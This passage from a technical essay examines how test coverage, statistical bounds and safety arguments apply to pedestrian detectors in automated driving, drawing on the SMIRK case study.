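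Measuring coverage against recorded encounters has the advantage that frequent cases count for more. Suppose a grid has 100 cells and a tester covers 95, but the other five account for 30% of all encounters with pedestrians. The tester has covered 95% of the cells but only 70% of the encounters. The weakness is that records contain only what has already happened where someone was recording.

Putze, Grundt and colleagues, of the German Aerospace Center, warn that in the worst case no manageable set of logical scenarios can cover an operational domain. A logical scenario gives a range for each value, such as a pedestrian's speed. They instead generate simulations from abstract scenarios, which cover more situations because they specify fewer details. Coverage percentages then need even more careful interpretation, because the abstract scenario "someone crosses in front of the car" covers most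 pedestrian accidents, yet a tester can complete it with a single run.

### Coverage inside the network

Some researchers measure coverage of the neural network instead of the world. Neuron coverage, the best-known measure of this kind, is

neuron coverage = neurons that at least one test activates / all neurons

Borg and colleagues mention DeepXplore, a 2017 method that alters pictures until similar driving networks disagree about them, while also trying to activate more neurons. A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a chosen threshold. DeepXplore doesn't require a list of situations or labelled pictures, so it can find problems that nobody thought of.

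But the ratio does not refer to pedestrians. If a network has never learned about umbrellas, it may have no neurons for them, and tests without umbrellas can activate every neuron it does have. This is the same problem as the missing line of code about snow. Errors also depend on combinations of neurons. A hundred neurons that are each on or off can form about 10³⁰ patterns, but two pictures with opposite patterns can activate all hundred.

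### Camera damage: 252 cells or 80 million

A grid can also describe the state of the camera. In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) list 22 factors that can degrade a car camera's pictures, sort them into five groups and make a grid for each group. Each factor has two or three states. Scratches, for example, can be absent, tolerable or bad enough to impair detection.

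| Group | Examples | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing differences | misaligned sensor, impure lens | 72 |
| Ageing | degraded lens, vibrating mount | 36 |
| Use | scratches, obstructions, displaced sensor | 108 |
| Environment | low light, extreme temperature | 12 |
| Interaction with the car | windscreen distortion, faulty power supply | 24 |

The five separate grids have 252 cells. Crossing them would give

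72 × 36 × 108 × 12 × 24 = 80,621,568

At SMIRK's median processing time of 22 milliseconds per picture, processing one picture for each of these cells would take about 20 days. Crossing the cells with SMIRK's 2,430 scenarios would raise that to about 137 years, at one picture per combination. The separate grids avoid this, but they never combine factors from different groups, such as a scratched lens and low light. A scratch may do the most harm at night, when it scatters light from oncoming headlights.

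Shahbeigi and colleagues reduce the grids by using dependencies between factors. If two things always occur together, testers can drop the cells in which only one occurs. This shrank only the grid for use, from 144 cells to 108. The rule that a vehicle impact always comes with a displaced sensor would account for the whole reduction. The paper also links scratches to obstructions and certain vehicle settings to displacement, but its printed extract of the grid still contains cells that break both links. Applying all three links strictly would leave 70 cells. A fourth link, between vibration and displacement, connects two groups, so it can't remove cells from either grid alone.

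Dropping cells is safe only if the dependency has no exceptions. The paper's example is that obstructions and scratches "often co-occur", which implies that sometimes they don't, as when a stone scratches a clean lens. If testers delete the cell for scratches without obstructions, their coverage rises although they have tested nothing new.

The framework is still a proposal. Its expert judgements are illustrative, and the paper reports no tests of a detector. Shahbeigi and colleagues intend each cell to define the conditions of one requirement. They leave it to future work to determine which cells matter most.

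### Does a detector behave alike throughout a cell?

Every coverage measure that divides situations into classes assumes that the system behaves alike in all situations within a class, or at least fails in the same way. Alexander and colleagues call this the uniformity hypothesis. If it is true, one test per class is enough. Otherwise, a class counted as covered may still contain failures that the test missed.

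SMIRK's own results contradict the assumption. The system tests treat all distances over 50 m as one class, but SMIRK missed children beyond 80 m more than a hundred times as often as those between 50 and 80 m away. A tester who placed the child at 60 m would count the class as covered and probably never see the problem.

Smaller cells are more likely to be uniform, but there are more of them, and no size guarantees uniformity because a network can react differently to two similar pictures. Testers can check a cell by running several different tests in it, though how many it needs is a statistical question. If some pass and others fail, the cell is not uniform and they should divide it. SMIRK's developers did something similar when they repeated each scenario with random changes of up to 10% in its numerical values. They report only that all the repeats passed, which again meant that SMIRK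 braked for pedestrians and ignored objects.

Alexander and colleagues want a reason for each division, such as experience of what has caused problems in similar systems. For pedestrian size, the projection formula provides such a reason. Developers could use pixel height to set the boundaries between distance classes, so that a distant child and a nearby one would fall into different classes.

### Does higher coverage find more failures?

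Coverage is useful for finding failures only if tests with higher coverage find more failures or different ones. Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, tested this by planting faults in a simple simulated car. (This is Heather Hawkins, not the Hawkins of AMLAS.) The car had to find a target on a random road map without hitting anything. They divided each of three distances, such as the distance from the start to the target, into six levels, which gave 216 cells.

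The coverage-guided method generated 20,000 maps and ran only those that filled an empty cell. The random method had the same computing time and ran every map it generated. The comparison was repeated five times, and each of seven faults was tried on every map.

| Average result | Coverage-guided | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Cells covered | about 170 (80%) | about 78 (36%) |
| Planted faults found | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
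| Faults revealed per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |
| Maps that revealed all seven | 27% | 20% |

More than doubling the coverage revealed no additional faults. Individually, the guided maps were slightly better at revealing faults, especially two that appeared only when the car overtook. The researchers think this is because those maps had longer routes, which make overtaking more likely. When they varied coverage between 38% and 68% in a further experiment, it explained only about 17% of the variation in how often runs revealed a fault (r² = 0.168).

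The planted faults were too easy to detect for the experiment to show a difference between the two methods. Hawkins and Alexander chose easy faults because their car was so unreliable that about a third of runs had an accident even without a planted fault. They expected coverage to help more with mature systems and rarer faults.

Later work has not supported that expectation so far. Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, used the more realistic CARLA simulator. Their program counted how often it had used each kind of weather and junction situation and favoured the least used. The car under test used a camera and a neural network to recognise another car at a junction and brake. Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*,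 reported that random tests revealed more failures than this systematic method when the car had planted faults, and about as many when it had none.

Proma and Alexander suspected the planted faults had been too obvious, so they repeated the experiment with milder ones. For example, Tahir and Alexander had raised the confidence needed to recognise a car from 0.70 to 0.95, but the new experiment raised it only to 0.80. Random testing still revealed more failures. One result suggests chance played a large part. When the researchers made the car brake only for objects within 1.5 m instead of 2.5 m, the systematic method recorded fewer failures than with no fault, even though braking later is unlikely to make a car safer.

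Both CARLA experiments also count repeats of the same failure, which may understate the value of coverage. A method that finds one failure 60 times scores higher than one that finds five different failures four times each, but a developer learns more from the second. Neither experiment included pedestrians, so they are only indirect evidence about pedestrian detectors.

In 2025, researchers extended situation coverage to other machines and combined it with other methods. *SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) applies it to a drone in a mine. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (2025) combines a situation grid with data on how a vehicle behaves to build a probabilistic model, which software checks against requirements from a hazard analysis. The grid here organises evidence about risk, which may be a better use for it than finding faults. The method still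 relies on the uniformity hypothesis, because the model needs behaviour data that represent each cell.

Researchers could use SMIRK's public images to compare random and evenly spread sampling for pedestrians, because they can first run the detector on all the verification images and find every miss. They could draw 1,000 images at random and another 1,000 spread evenly over cells of figure, distance, direction and position in the picture, then count how many of the cells with known misses each sample reveals. Repeating the draws a few hundred times would show whether any difference was due to chance.

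## How many independent tests a claim needs

One success in a cell is weak evidence about its miss rate, because a detector that misses half the pedestrians there still has an even chance of passing. Testers can calculate how many successes they need if they draw the cases at random from those the claim covers and the cases are independent, so that one result doesn't help predict the next.

### The zero-failure bound

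Suppose a detector misses a share p of pedestrians. It finds one randomly drawn pedestrian with probability 1 − p, and n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which such a perfect run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the approximation is −ln 0.05, rounded from 2.996. After 20 successes and no misses, the limit is still 14%. Testers can solve the formula for the number of trials needed to reach a chosen limit. They must multiply that number by 2,430 if they want to support the claim separately in each cell of SMIRK's grid for system tests.

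| Highest permitted miss rate | Trials without a miss | Trials for 2,430 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 42 | about 102,000 |
| 1% | 299 | about 727,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 7.3 million |

*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) makes the general point that dividing scenarios into classes does not reduce the overall test effort.

A cell with a miss rate above 7% has at most a 5% chance of getting through its 42 trials without a miss. But if every cell has to pass, good detectors will fail too. A detector that misses 0.1% of pedestrians in every cell, one-seventieth of the 7% limit, would record a miss in about 100 of the 2,430 cells.

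Testers can avoid this by permitting some misses and running more trials. If they permit one miss, they need 66 trials to support the 7% limit. But they have to choose the rule beforehand. If they plan 42 trials, see one miss and then decide to continue to 66, a detector with a miss rate of exactly 7% has a 7.4% chance of passing, not 5%. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), a review from the Technical University of Darmstadt and the car-parts maker Continental, rules out extending a failed test of this kind for the same reason.

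### Why video frames are not independent trials

SMIRK's verification set contains 202,712 images of pedestrians, but they come from only 1,848 sequences (three figures, each following 616 scripts), with about 110 images per sequence. Consecutive images are almost identical because, at ten images per second, someone walking at 1 m/s moves only 10 cm from one image to the next. When Borg and colleagues divided their development data, they therefore kept each sequence in one part so that almost identical images would not end up in both.

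Their results also show that the misses cluster. Within 80 m, the detector alone missed 210 of about 152,000 pedestrians. If those misses had been independent, about three of the 152,395 runs of five consecutive images would have contained two or more misses, but 201 did.

The design effect measures how much information such clustering costs. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two images from the same sequence, and σ² the variance of a single result. The sum of m results then has the variance

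mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²

The second term comes from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of images, and it would be zero if they were independent. Dividing the whole expression by mσ² gives

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of images by the design effect gives the number of independent images that would be equally informative. Nobody has published the correlation ρ for SMIRK, but a value of 0.5 would give a design effect of about 55.

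| Assumed correlation ρ | Equivalent independent images |
|---|---|
| 0 | 202,712 |
| 0.1 | about 17,100 |
| 0.5 | about 3,700 |
| 1 | 1,848 |

Recording new sequences would help much more than taking more images per sequence with a faster camera. At 30 images per second, the set would grow to about 608,000 images, but if the correlation stayed at 0.5, this would add the equivalent of only about 20 independent images.

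The same mistake occurs in fluid simulation, where *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025) warns that treating correlated data as independent makes confidence intervals too narrow. One remedy is to resample whole sequences. Testers randomly draw as many sequences as the original set contains, allowing repeats, and calculate the miss rate. They do this many times, and the spread of the results gives a confidence interval that accounts for the clustering. *Population-Scalable Multi-Agent World Modeling across Scene Geometries* (2026) does this with recorded episodes, and notes that the intervals cover sampling uncertainty but not the detector's bias. Resampling also fails if the detector missed nobody, because every resample then has a miss rate of zero.

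*Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2022) measures whether a detector behaves consistently on images that look alike to people. Near-identical images, such as consecutive video frames, are still useful for this. They can also help check SMIRK's limit on repeated misses, which is assessed per sequence.

### The unit depends on the claim

Even 1,848 is too high a count of independent tests for some claims. For the claim that SMIRK finds three particular figures on paths like the scripted ones, each sequence can count as a trial, although the developers laid out the paths on a regular grid rather than at random. For the claim "irrespective of appearance", each person counts as one trial, because another thousand sequences of the same woman in the same suit add no evidence about other people.

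Suppose testers draw three people at random, film each from every angle and find that the detector recognises all three. The upper limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/3) = 63%

At 95% confidence, the detector could therefore still fail for up to 63% of appearances. To lower that limit to 7%, it would have to succeed with all of 42 randomly drawn people, and to lower it to 0.1%, with all of 2,995. SMIRK's three pedestrian figures don't support even the 63% limit, because they are not a random sample of pedestrians on real roads.

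The results for the three figures show how much can depend on one person. Of the 2,762 correct detections that SMIRK's input monitor cancelled, 13 were of the woman in business clothes, 203 of the child and 2,546 of the construction worker. All three followed the same scripts, so each should account for about 29,000 of the pedestrians within 50 m. On that assumption, SMIRK with its monitor on missed about 9% of the worker's appearances at that range, which is above the 7% limit, although its overall miss rate was 3.4%. Borg and colleagues call children the most troublesome slice, which is true if distant pedestrians are counted, but within 50 m SMIRK missed the worker ten times as often as the child. If the third figure had been another office worker, the testers might not have noticed the problem.

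A claim that a detector works across locations needs to be tested on a sample of locations. The images in the York and Bosch crossing study came from five. Even if the researchers had chosen those at random and the detector had worked at all five, the results would show with 95% confidence only that it fails at no more than 45% of locations.

### Estimating what testers have not seen

These bounds tell testers how often the detector may fail on cases like the ones they drew. A separate question is how many kinds of case are missing from the sample altogether. The usual answer is the Good–Turing estimate, published in 1953:

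probability that the next case is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of cases

Suppose testers record what 200 randomly chosen pedestrians are carrying. They find 120 people with nothing, 40 with a backpack, 25 with a handbag, eight with an umbrella and three with a pram. The other four carry a ladder, a cello, a mattress and a rolled-up carpet. Four kinds of object appear exactly once, so the chance that the next pedestrian carries a kind of object not yet seen is about 4/200 = 2%.

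This is because exactly four of the 200 people in the sample have an object that would be new to someone who had seen only the other 199.

The estimate depends on how the testers classify what they see. If they group the ladder, cello, mattress and carpet as "large objects", no kind appears exactly once and the estimate falls to zero, even though the pedestrians are the same. The estimate can also be far off in a small sample. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case mean squared error between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n. For 200 pedestrians, that means a typical error of about 5.5 percentage points in the worst case, more than twice the estimate itself.

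A kind of case can also appear in the data too rarely to test. The three people with prams no longer count as unseen, but they are far fewer than the 42 needed for the 7% limit. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing estimate to conditions with fewer examples than a chosen minimum, which suits a safety argument better than counting only conditions with no examples.

Developers usually check the estimate repeatedly and stop testing when it is low enough. This creates the same problem as extending a failed test, because they are likely to stop when the estimate happens to be too low. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, offer a bound that stays valid however often it is checked. They count new kinds of failure, such as the first missed person with an umbrella.

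Their method is based on an imaginary bet. To test whether the chance of a new kind of failure is still at least u, a gambler starts with one unit of money, and each test multiplies it by

1 + λ(u − y)

Here y is 1 if the test reveals a new kind of failure and 0 if it doesn't, and λ sets the size of the bet. With u = 1% and λ = 0.5, the gambler's money grows by 0.5% after each test that reveals no new kind of failure and falls by nearly half after each test that does. If the true chance of a new kind of failure is u or higher, the bet makes no profit on average, and the money has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. If it does reach 20, the testers can conclude with 95% confidence that the true chance is below u. The full method combines many bet sizes and starting times, because the chance of a new kind of failure falls as the testers discover more of them. Li and colleagues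 tried it on records of AI coding agents, where it gave tighter bounds than a Good–Turing limit corrected for repeated checking. Nobody appears to have applied it to pedestrian recognition.

### Collecting every type of scenario

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, treat completeness as a coupon-collector problem, which is like working out how many random packets of stickers it takes to complete a set. The stickers are scenario types, such as a lane change, and the packets are recorded drives.

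Developers start with the frequency of each known scenario type and add a hypothetical unseen type with an assumed probability, such as 0.001. They scale the other frequencies down so that the probabilities still sum to 1. A computer then draws scenarios at random until every type has appeared, and repeats this many times to find how many draws are enough in 95% of runs. If the developers have already recorded more scenarios than that without finding a new type, they can stop collecting.

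| Source of the frequencies | Types | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hauer, invented motorway data | 15 | 2,991 |
| Hauer, invented motorway data | 45 | 3,001 |
| Hauer, invented city data | 30 | 46,007 |
| Roßberg, recorded motorway data | 64 | 3,853 |
| Roßberg, recorded motorway data | 128 | 29,986 |
| Roßberg, recorded motorway data | 253 | 35,773 |

The first result is almost the same as the 2,995 trials of the zero-failure bound because the more common types have nearly always appeared by the time a type with probability 0.001 does. The result therefore depends almost entirely on how many trials can pass before one rare event occurs.

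Hauer and colleagues concluded that the number of known types doesn't seem to matter, but Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*. They used a neural network to sort drone recordings of German motorways into categories, and needed about nine times as many samples with 253 categories as with 64.

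The two findings can be reconciled because the number of samples needed depends on the rarest type, and a finer division creates rarer types. Hauer and colleagues' city data already included 15 types with probabilities of 0.0005 or less, which is why the figure in that row is so high. Roßberg and colleagues' training set had 9,841 scenes, so a category with a single scene would have a frequency of about 0.0001. The zero-failure formula then gives about 29,500 samples, close to their result for 128 categories.

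They also balanced the data so that staying in lane, changing left and changing right were about equally common. This is sensible for training a network, but it means that their frequencies no longer describe real traffic.

The coupon-collector guarantee also applies to each type separately. If 10,000 rare types each had a probability of 0.00001, they would together make up a tenth of all traffic. After 50,000 samples, developers could be confident of having seen any given type with a probability of 0.0001, yet the types still missing would account for about 6% of traffic. The Good–Turing estimate of that missing share would also be about 6%, because about 3,000 of the 50,000 samples would be of types that had appeared exactly once. Good–Turing is the better of the two methods for a claim about total risk.

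Both methods need independent samples from a stable process, meaning that things appear as often during recording as they will when the car is in use. Hauer and colleagues warn that more driving in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal the scenarios found in the mountains. Summer recordings likewise contain few scarves and snow-covered kerbs, so a Good–Turing estimate from them would give only the chance of something new on another summer day. Li and colleagues' method can correct for a difference between the test and the real world, but only if the developers know what it is. Neither method applies to scripted images like SMIRK's, because the developers chose how often everything appears.

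### Pooling the cells

Testing each cell in isolation wastes information, because similar cells tend to have similar miss rates. If a detector finds adults at 20, 30 and 40 m, it probably finds them at 35 m. A hierarchical model uses this similarity by treating the cells' miss rates as draws from a common distribution, which it estimates from all the data. The estimate for a cell with many trials stays close to that cell's own result, while the estimate for a cell with few trials moves towards those of the other cells.

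Suppose results from similar cells suggest a miss rate of about 1%, and the model gives this as much weight as 100 trials. (Formally, the prior is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 99.) A new cell has ten trials and no misses. On its own, its 95% upper limit is 26%. With pooling, it is

1 − 0.05^(1/109) = 2.7%

Most of that improvement comes from the assumption that the cell resembles its neighbours. One cell in SMIRK's results does not: beyond 80 m, the system missed 24% of children but almost no adults. At a miss rate of 24%, ten trials have about a 1 in 16 chance of containing no misses, and a model that pooled the children with the adults would then give a limit of 2.7% for the children's miss rate. Testers can reduce this risk by pooling only cells they have a physical reason to think similar, such as those with the same pixel height, and by keeping some data back to check the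 model's predictions. This calculation is Bayesian, and Betschinske and colleagues rate the threat to validity from Bayesian methods anywhere from negative to positive, depending on the method.

### Weighting by exposure

A grid gives common and rare encounters the same weight. To estimate how often the car will miss people in use, testers weight the miss rate for each cell or group by its exposure, the share of real encounters that fall in it.

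The choice of weights can change the answer considerably. Borg and colleagues compare their images with Swedish statistics on population and pedestrian accidents. The table applies the shares from those statistics to SMIRK's approximate miss rates within 50 m, with the monitor on: 0.9% for the child, 9% for the man and 0.3% for the woman. It only illustrates the arithmetic, because one construction worker represents all Swedish men.

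| Weights | Aged 0–19 | Men | Women | Weighted miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, as in the images | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3.4% |
| Population | 23% | 39% | 38% | 3.8% |
| Pedestrian accidents | 27% | 31% | 42% | 3.1% |
| Fatal pedestrian accidents | 12% | 57% | 31% | 5.3% |

None of these is exactly exposure. Population figures ignore how much people walk, and accident figures count only the encounters that went wrong.

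Critics object that a weighted average hides poor performance on rare groups. If one pedestrian in a hundred wears workwear and the detector misses 9% of them but 0.5% of everyone else, the weighted miss rate is about 0.6%. Halving the miss rate for workers would lower the weighted rate by less than 0.05 percentage points, so a developer who optimised only the weighted rate would have little reason to try. Yet the 9% rate is the one that matters for road workers, who spend the whole day near traffic.

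Exposure weighting is the right way to estimate total harm, but it can't show that the detector works irrespective of pose, size or appearance. That requires a separate limit for each group, which affects how testers should sample. If wheelchair users are one pedestrian in a thousand, a random sample needs about 42,000 pedestrians to include 42 of them. Recruiting 42 wheelchair users directly is far cheaper. Testers can then check the limit for that group and give it its true weight in the overall estimate.

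Some recent SOTIF work also moves away from a single aggregate. *When and How Severely* (2026) studies neural networks that plan a car's path under sensor noise. It sets a separate noise limit, with a confidence interval, for each of six scenarios, and adds a limit on the share of severe failures. A single noise limit for all six scenarios would have been needlessly strict for four of them.

### From trials to kilometres

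ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, contains the zero-failure bound in another form. If A is the highest acceptable rate of an event per kilometre and α is the permitted chance of passing a system that is too dangerous, the car must drive

distance = −ln(α) / A

without a single such event. For one event per 10 million km and α = 5%, that is about 30 million km. The formula assumes that events are independent and occur at a constant rate, so the route has to represent real driving.

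Betschinske and colleagues examine ways to shorten this distance, using emergency braking as their example. One way is to separate the hazardous behaviour from the harm. Most ghost braking hurts nobody, because an injury requires a car close behind whose driver can't stop in time. Suppose (these numbers are invented) a car is close behind in 20% of cases, its driver fails to stop in 10% of those, and half of the resulting collisions cause an injury. Then one ghost braking in a hundred causes an injury. To keep injuries to one per 10 million km, the developers can accept one ghost braking per 100,000 km and need only about 300,000 km of driving without one.

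For missed pedestrians, it helps more to separate the miss from the encounter:

dangerous misses per km = emergencies per km × share of emergencies in which the system misses the person

Suppose the developers can accept one dangerous miss per 10 million km, and records from existing cars show at most one emergency per 100,000 km. The system may then miss up to 1% of emergencies. If the developers establish both the emergency rate and the miss rate with 97.5% confidence, the combined claim holds with at least 95% confidence. For the miss rate, 368 independent emergencies without a miss are enough. The developers can stage these on a track or in a simulator instead of waiting for them over 30 million km of driving.

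This greatly reduces the testing needed, but the 368 emergencies have to resemble a random sample of real ones in clothing, light, speed and everything else that affects detection. A track test with one dummy covers far too little of that variation. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that every method they examined has gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none can fully replace driving on real roads. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation*, a Darmstadt paper on highly automated vehicles, converts the required distance into a number of scenarios and finds that this number is about ten times what developers can feasibly simulate.

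## A safety argument from coverage, premise by premise

Test results support a claim about pedestrians on real roads only through an argument. The best argument from coverage starts with a grid of conditions in which the detector has met its target in every cell, with enough independent trials in each. It then needs five premises:

1. The dimensions of the grid are the ones that matter for detection.
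2. The detector behaves alike throughout each cell.
3. The test images represent the images that the car's camera will take.
4. The pass mark in each cell follows from what braking needs.
5. A run-time check catches whatever lies outside the tested cells.

Pose, size and appearance are dimensions of the grid. The run-time check is meant to extend the claim from the tested cells to all situations in the ODD.

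In 2019, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, wrote the inference behind such arguments as an implication. In simplified form:

score on the test set > test target ⇒ probability of meeting the requirement > required probability

Developers can measure the left side, but a safety case needs the right side. Burton and colleagues at York and Bosch say developers must show four things before the implication holds. The tests must be able to reveal the faults that matter, the sample must be representative, and the test target must correlate with the performance the car needs. The results must extend to the whole domain, including failures with causes not yet known. The researchers found gaps in two common kinds of evidence, ordinary test sets and proofs of robustness to small image changes. They concluded that existing methods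 provide evidence of "only limited value" for a safety case.

### Are the listed dimensions the ones that matter?

Developers usually justify their list of dimensions with taxonomies, accident records and expert review. SMIRK's reviewers, for example, noticed that the requirements lacked size and appearance. Developers can also get evidence from the network itself. Burton and colleagues trained a compact network, SqueezeNet, on street images and examined its feature maps, which show where in a picture the network has detected a particular pattern. They chose ten maps that responded mainly to people's lower bodies, then masked the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 images from Munich. The maps were active for the lower body 80–85% of the time before masking and 5–25% afterwards.

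The drop is partly a result of the experiment's design, because a masked area contains no legs to respond to. The paper also gives no miss rates for the masked people. But the result suggests a dimension missing from the researchers' requirement, which specified only what percentage of a person may be hidden. A person behind a low wall and a person behind a tilted umbrella could therefore fall into the same cell, although only the second has visible legs.

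No review can prove that a list is complete, and reviewers who have read the same standards and accident reports as the developers may overlook the same things. Developers can still check how much the omissions matter. They can draw pedestrians at random from recordings made in the ODD, without using the grid, and compare the miss rate with the one the grid predicts. If the predicted rate is 1%, they should expect about 10 misses among 1,000 independent pedestrians, and 25 misses would mean that the grid almost certainly lacks something important. If they find about 10, any missing dimension is either harmless or too rare to affect the average, so a small group such as wheelchair users could still be at risk.

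### Differences within a cell

Some evidence supports the premise that a detector behaves similarly throughout a cell. SMIRK passed all its system tests again when the testers changed the numerical values by up to 10%. Richard Hawkins, the lead author of AMLAS, describes a more informative test in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (2025). BSI, the British standards body, published his report as a worked example of ISO/PAS 8800, the international specification on AI safety in road vehicles. The detector in the report recognises stop signs rather than pedestrians.

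In the example, the testers add more and more artificial haze to the images. They score the detector by mean average precision, which combines missed signs, false alarms and badly placed boxes into one number between 0 and 1. The chosen model stays at or above the required 0.9 until the haze reaches a strength of 0.5. Testing a range of haze strengths is better than running a single test in a cell called "fog", because it shows where performance starts to fall, so the developers can put the cell's boundary there.

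However, a detector's output can change within a cell because of factors the grid leaves out. In *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Oldenburg, Feifel (2025) added salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, to an image from a public set of street images. A state-of-the-art detector no longer detected the pedestrian directly in front of the car. The person's pose, size and clothes were the same in both images, so a grid of those dimensions would put both images in the same cell.

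One picture can't show how often this happens, but it is enough to refute the premise in its strict form. Developers can replace the premise with a statistical claim, that the detector misses at most 7% of the pedestrians in a cell. Testers then need dozens of independent trials per cell instead of one, drawn in the same proportions the car will meet on the road. If one picture in ten on the road is noisy, about one in ten test pictures should be too.

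### From simulated to real images

For SMIRK, the premise that test images represent those the system will meet in operation is true almost by definition, because the system operates only in the simulator that produced them. The same images would be poor evidence of how it would perform in a car on a real road, because they contain only what developers have scripted. Borg and colleagues report that there is "barely any variation in the scenarios" apart from clouds moving across the sky.

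This limits what the detector can learn about things that aren't pedestrians. On a real road, the camera would record trees, signposts and dustbins without anyone planning it. SMIRK's developers had to add pictures of cylinders before the detector could tell people from simple shapes, and they say that how to specify such negative examples for simulated data remains an open question. The radar is also simplified, with the same signature for every pedestrian and a sphere's signature for every other object. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the system test results. In earlier work, they had also found that very similar scenarios can have considerably different results in two different simulators. Developers therefore can't assume that simulator results will carry over to a real road.

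Recent results from training on simulated images are more encouraging. Feifel trained a detector on labelled synthetic images and unlabelled real ones, and reports that it adapted successfully to the real world. He designed the network to recognise body parts to help it adapt. But his method still needed real images, and synthetic images can be useful for training a detector even if they are too easy for testing it.

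Hawkins uses synthetic images for both purposes. When the example's data contain too few pictures of heavy rain, the developers create more with generative AI and check a random sample of these for relevance and accuracy. This is sensible, but a picture can pass human inspection and still differ from a real one in ways that affect the network. The salt-and-pepper example shows that even small differences between pixels can have this effect.

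The best reply is to measure the gap. Developers can record ordinary street scenes, recreate each one in the simulator and run the detector on both versions. Let d be the share of pairs in which it finds the simulated pedestrian but misses the real one. Every real miss is either a miss in the simulator too or one of these pairs, so

real miss rate ≤ simulated miss rate + d

If 299 randomly chosen pairs contain no such case, d is below 1% with 95% confidence. If separate tests show, also with 95% confidence, that the simulated miss rate is below 1%, then the real miss rate is below 2% with at least 90% confidence. This holds only if the recreated scenes are typical of the simulated tests. A parked car can record people crossing the road normally, so nobody has to stage a dangerous encounter. But the bound applies only to the kinds of scene in the recordings, so pairs recorded in summer would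 not cover snow.

### Pass marks and braking

SMIRK's developers took their 93% accuracy target from an example in AMLAS. Hawkins describes how developers could derive a target instead. They decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, and use the number of signs along that distance to calculate the permitted probability of missing any one sign. They then work out how many pictures of a sign the camera takes as the car approaches, how many detections the software needs before it acts, and how far away the car has to start braking on a poor road. In Hawkins's example, the detector must therefore find stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 m.

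This is the right order of steps, but Hawkins gives no figures for the earlier ones, so a reader can't check that 95% follows from them. The developers then translate the target a second time, into a mean average precision of at least 0.90. That score can stay the same if a detector misses more signs but raises fewer false alarms. Hawkins says the developers have to justify the threshold by showing that it satisfies the original requirements, and his example leaves that work to them. He also asks them to show that the detector is no worse than a competent human driver at spotting stop signs in fog, but the haze test compares the detector only with the 0.9 target.

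A per-frame target has a deeper problem, because it doesn't distinguish brief misses from permanent ones. Suppose a car passes 20 stop signs, and the camera takes 100 pictures of each. A detector that misses each sign in five of its pictures, scattered among the 100, scores 95%, and the car can stop every time. A detector that finds 19 signs in every picture but never finds the twentieth also scores 95%, and the car drives past that sign.

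SMIRK's 7% limit on misses has the same weakness. If misses were independent, the detector would miss a person in five consecutive images less than twice in a million attempts, but if it always missed the same 7% of people, this would happen 7% of the time. SMIRK's requirement on repeated misses helps, but it is also an average over all sequences, so the detector could meet it and still miss a small group of people every time.

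Developers can avoid this by setting the pass mark per encounter. For example, they could require the detector to recognise the pedestrian while the car can still stop in at least 99% of emergencies. Testers would then score each encounter once, however many pictures it contains. This would leave fewer trials, but each would measure whether the detector recognised the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop.

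### What SMIRK's input monitor caught

The argument's last premise requires a run-time check that flags inputs the tests did not cover. SMIRK's input monitor, the autoencoder that rejects unfamiliar images, is a simple version of such a check. The table shows its effect on the verification images.

| | Detector alone | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| False positives within 80 m | 330 | 23 |
| Misses within 80 m | 210 | 2,972 |
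| Misses of the man, all distances | 54 | 2,600 |
| Misses of the woman, all distances | 74 | 87 |
| Misses of the child, all distances | 4,126 | 4,329 |

The monitor worked as designed, rejecting every cube and pyramid that the detector had mistaken for a person. Most of the 23 remaining false positives were distant children with badly fitting boxes. False positives fell from 0.21% to 0.015% of images, so the detector met the 0.1% limit only with the monitor.

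But the monitor also rejected 2,546 of the 69,292 images of the man, a construction worker, and so cancelled many correct detections. The detector alone had recognised him in almost every image, although it had been trained on three adults in office and casual clothes. The monitor probably rejected him because of his work clothes, since the developers had trained it on the same three adults. They had also set its threshold using validation images that contained no other people, so that it would reject about as many of those images as there were cylinders in them. The internal tests did not reveal the problem. They used a woman in casual clothes and a man in business casual clothes, and the monitor cancelled only 21 correct detections in nearly 135,000.

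Borg and colleagues publish these counts but do not discuss the worker, even in their log of erroneous behaviour. The system missed about 9% of his appearances within 50 m, but they conclude that it meets the requirement because the overall miss rate at that range stayed well under the permitted 7%.

The system tests didn't reveal the problem either. The plan included four scenarios with the worker, and SMIRK braked in all of them. If SMIRK had a 9% chance of rejecting him each time, it would still brake in all four about two times in three.

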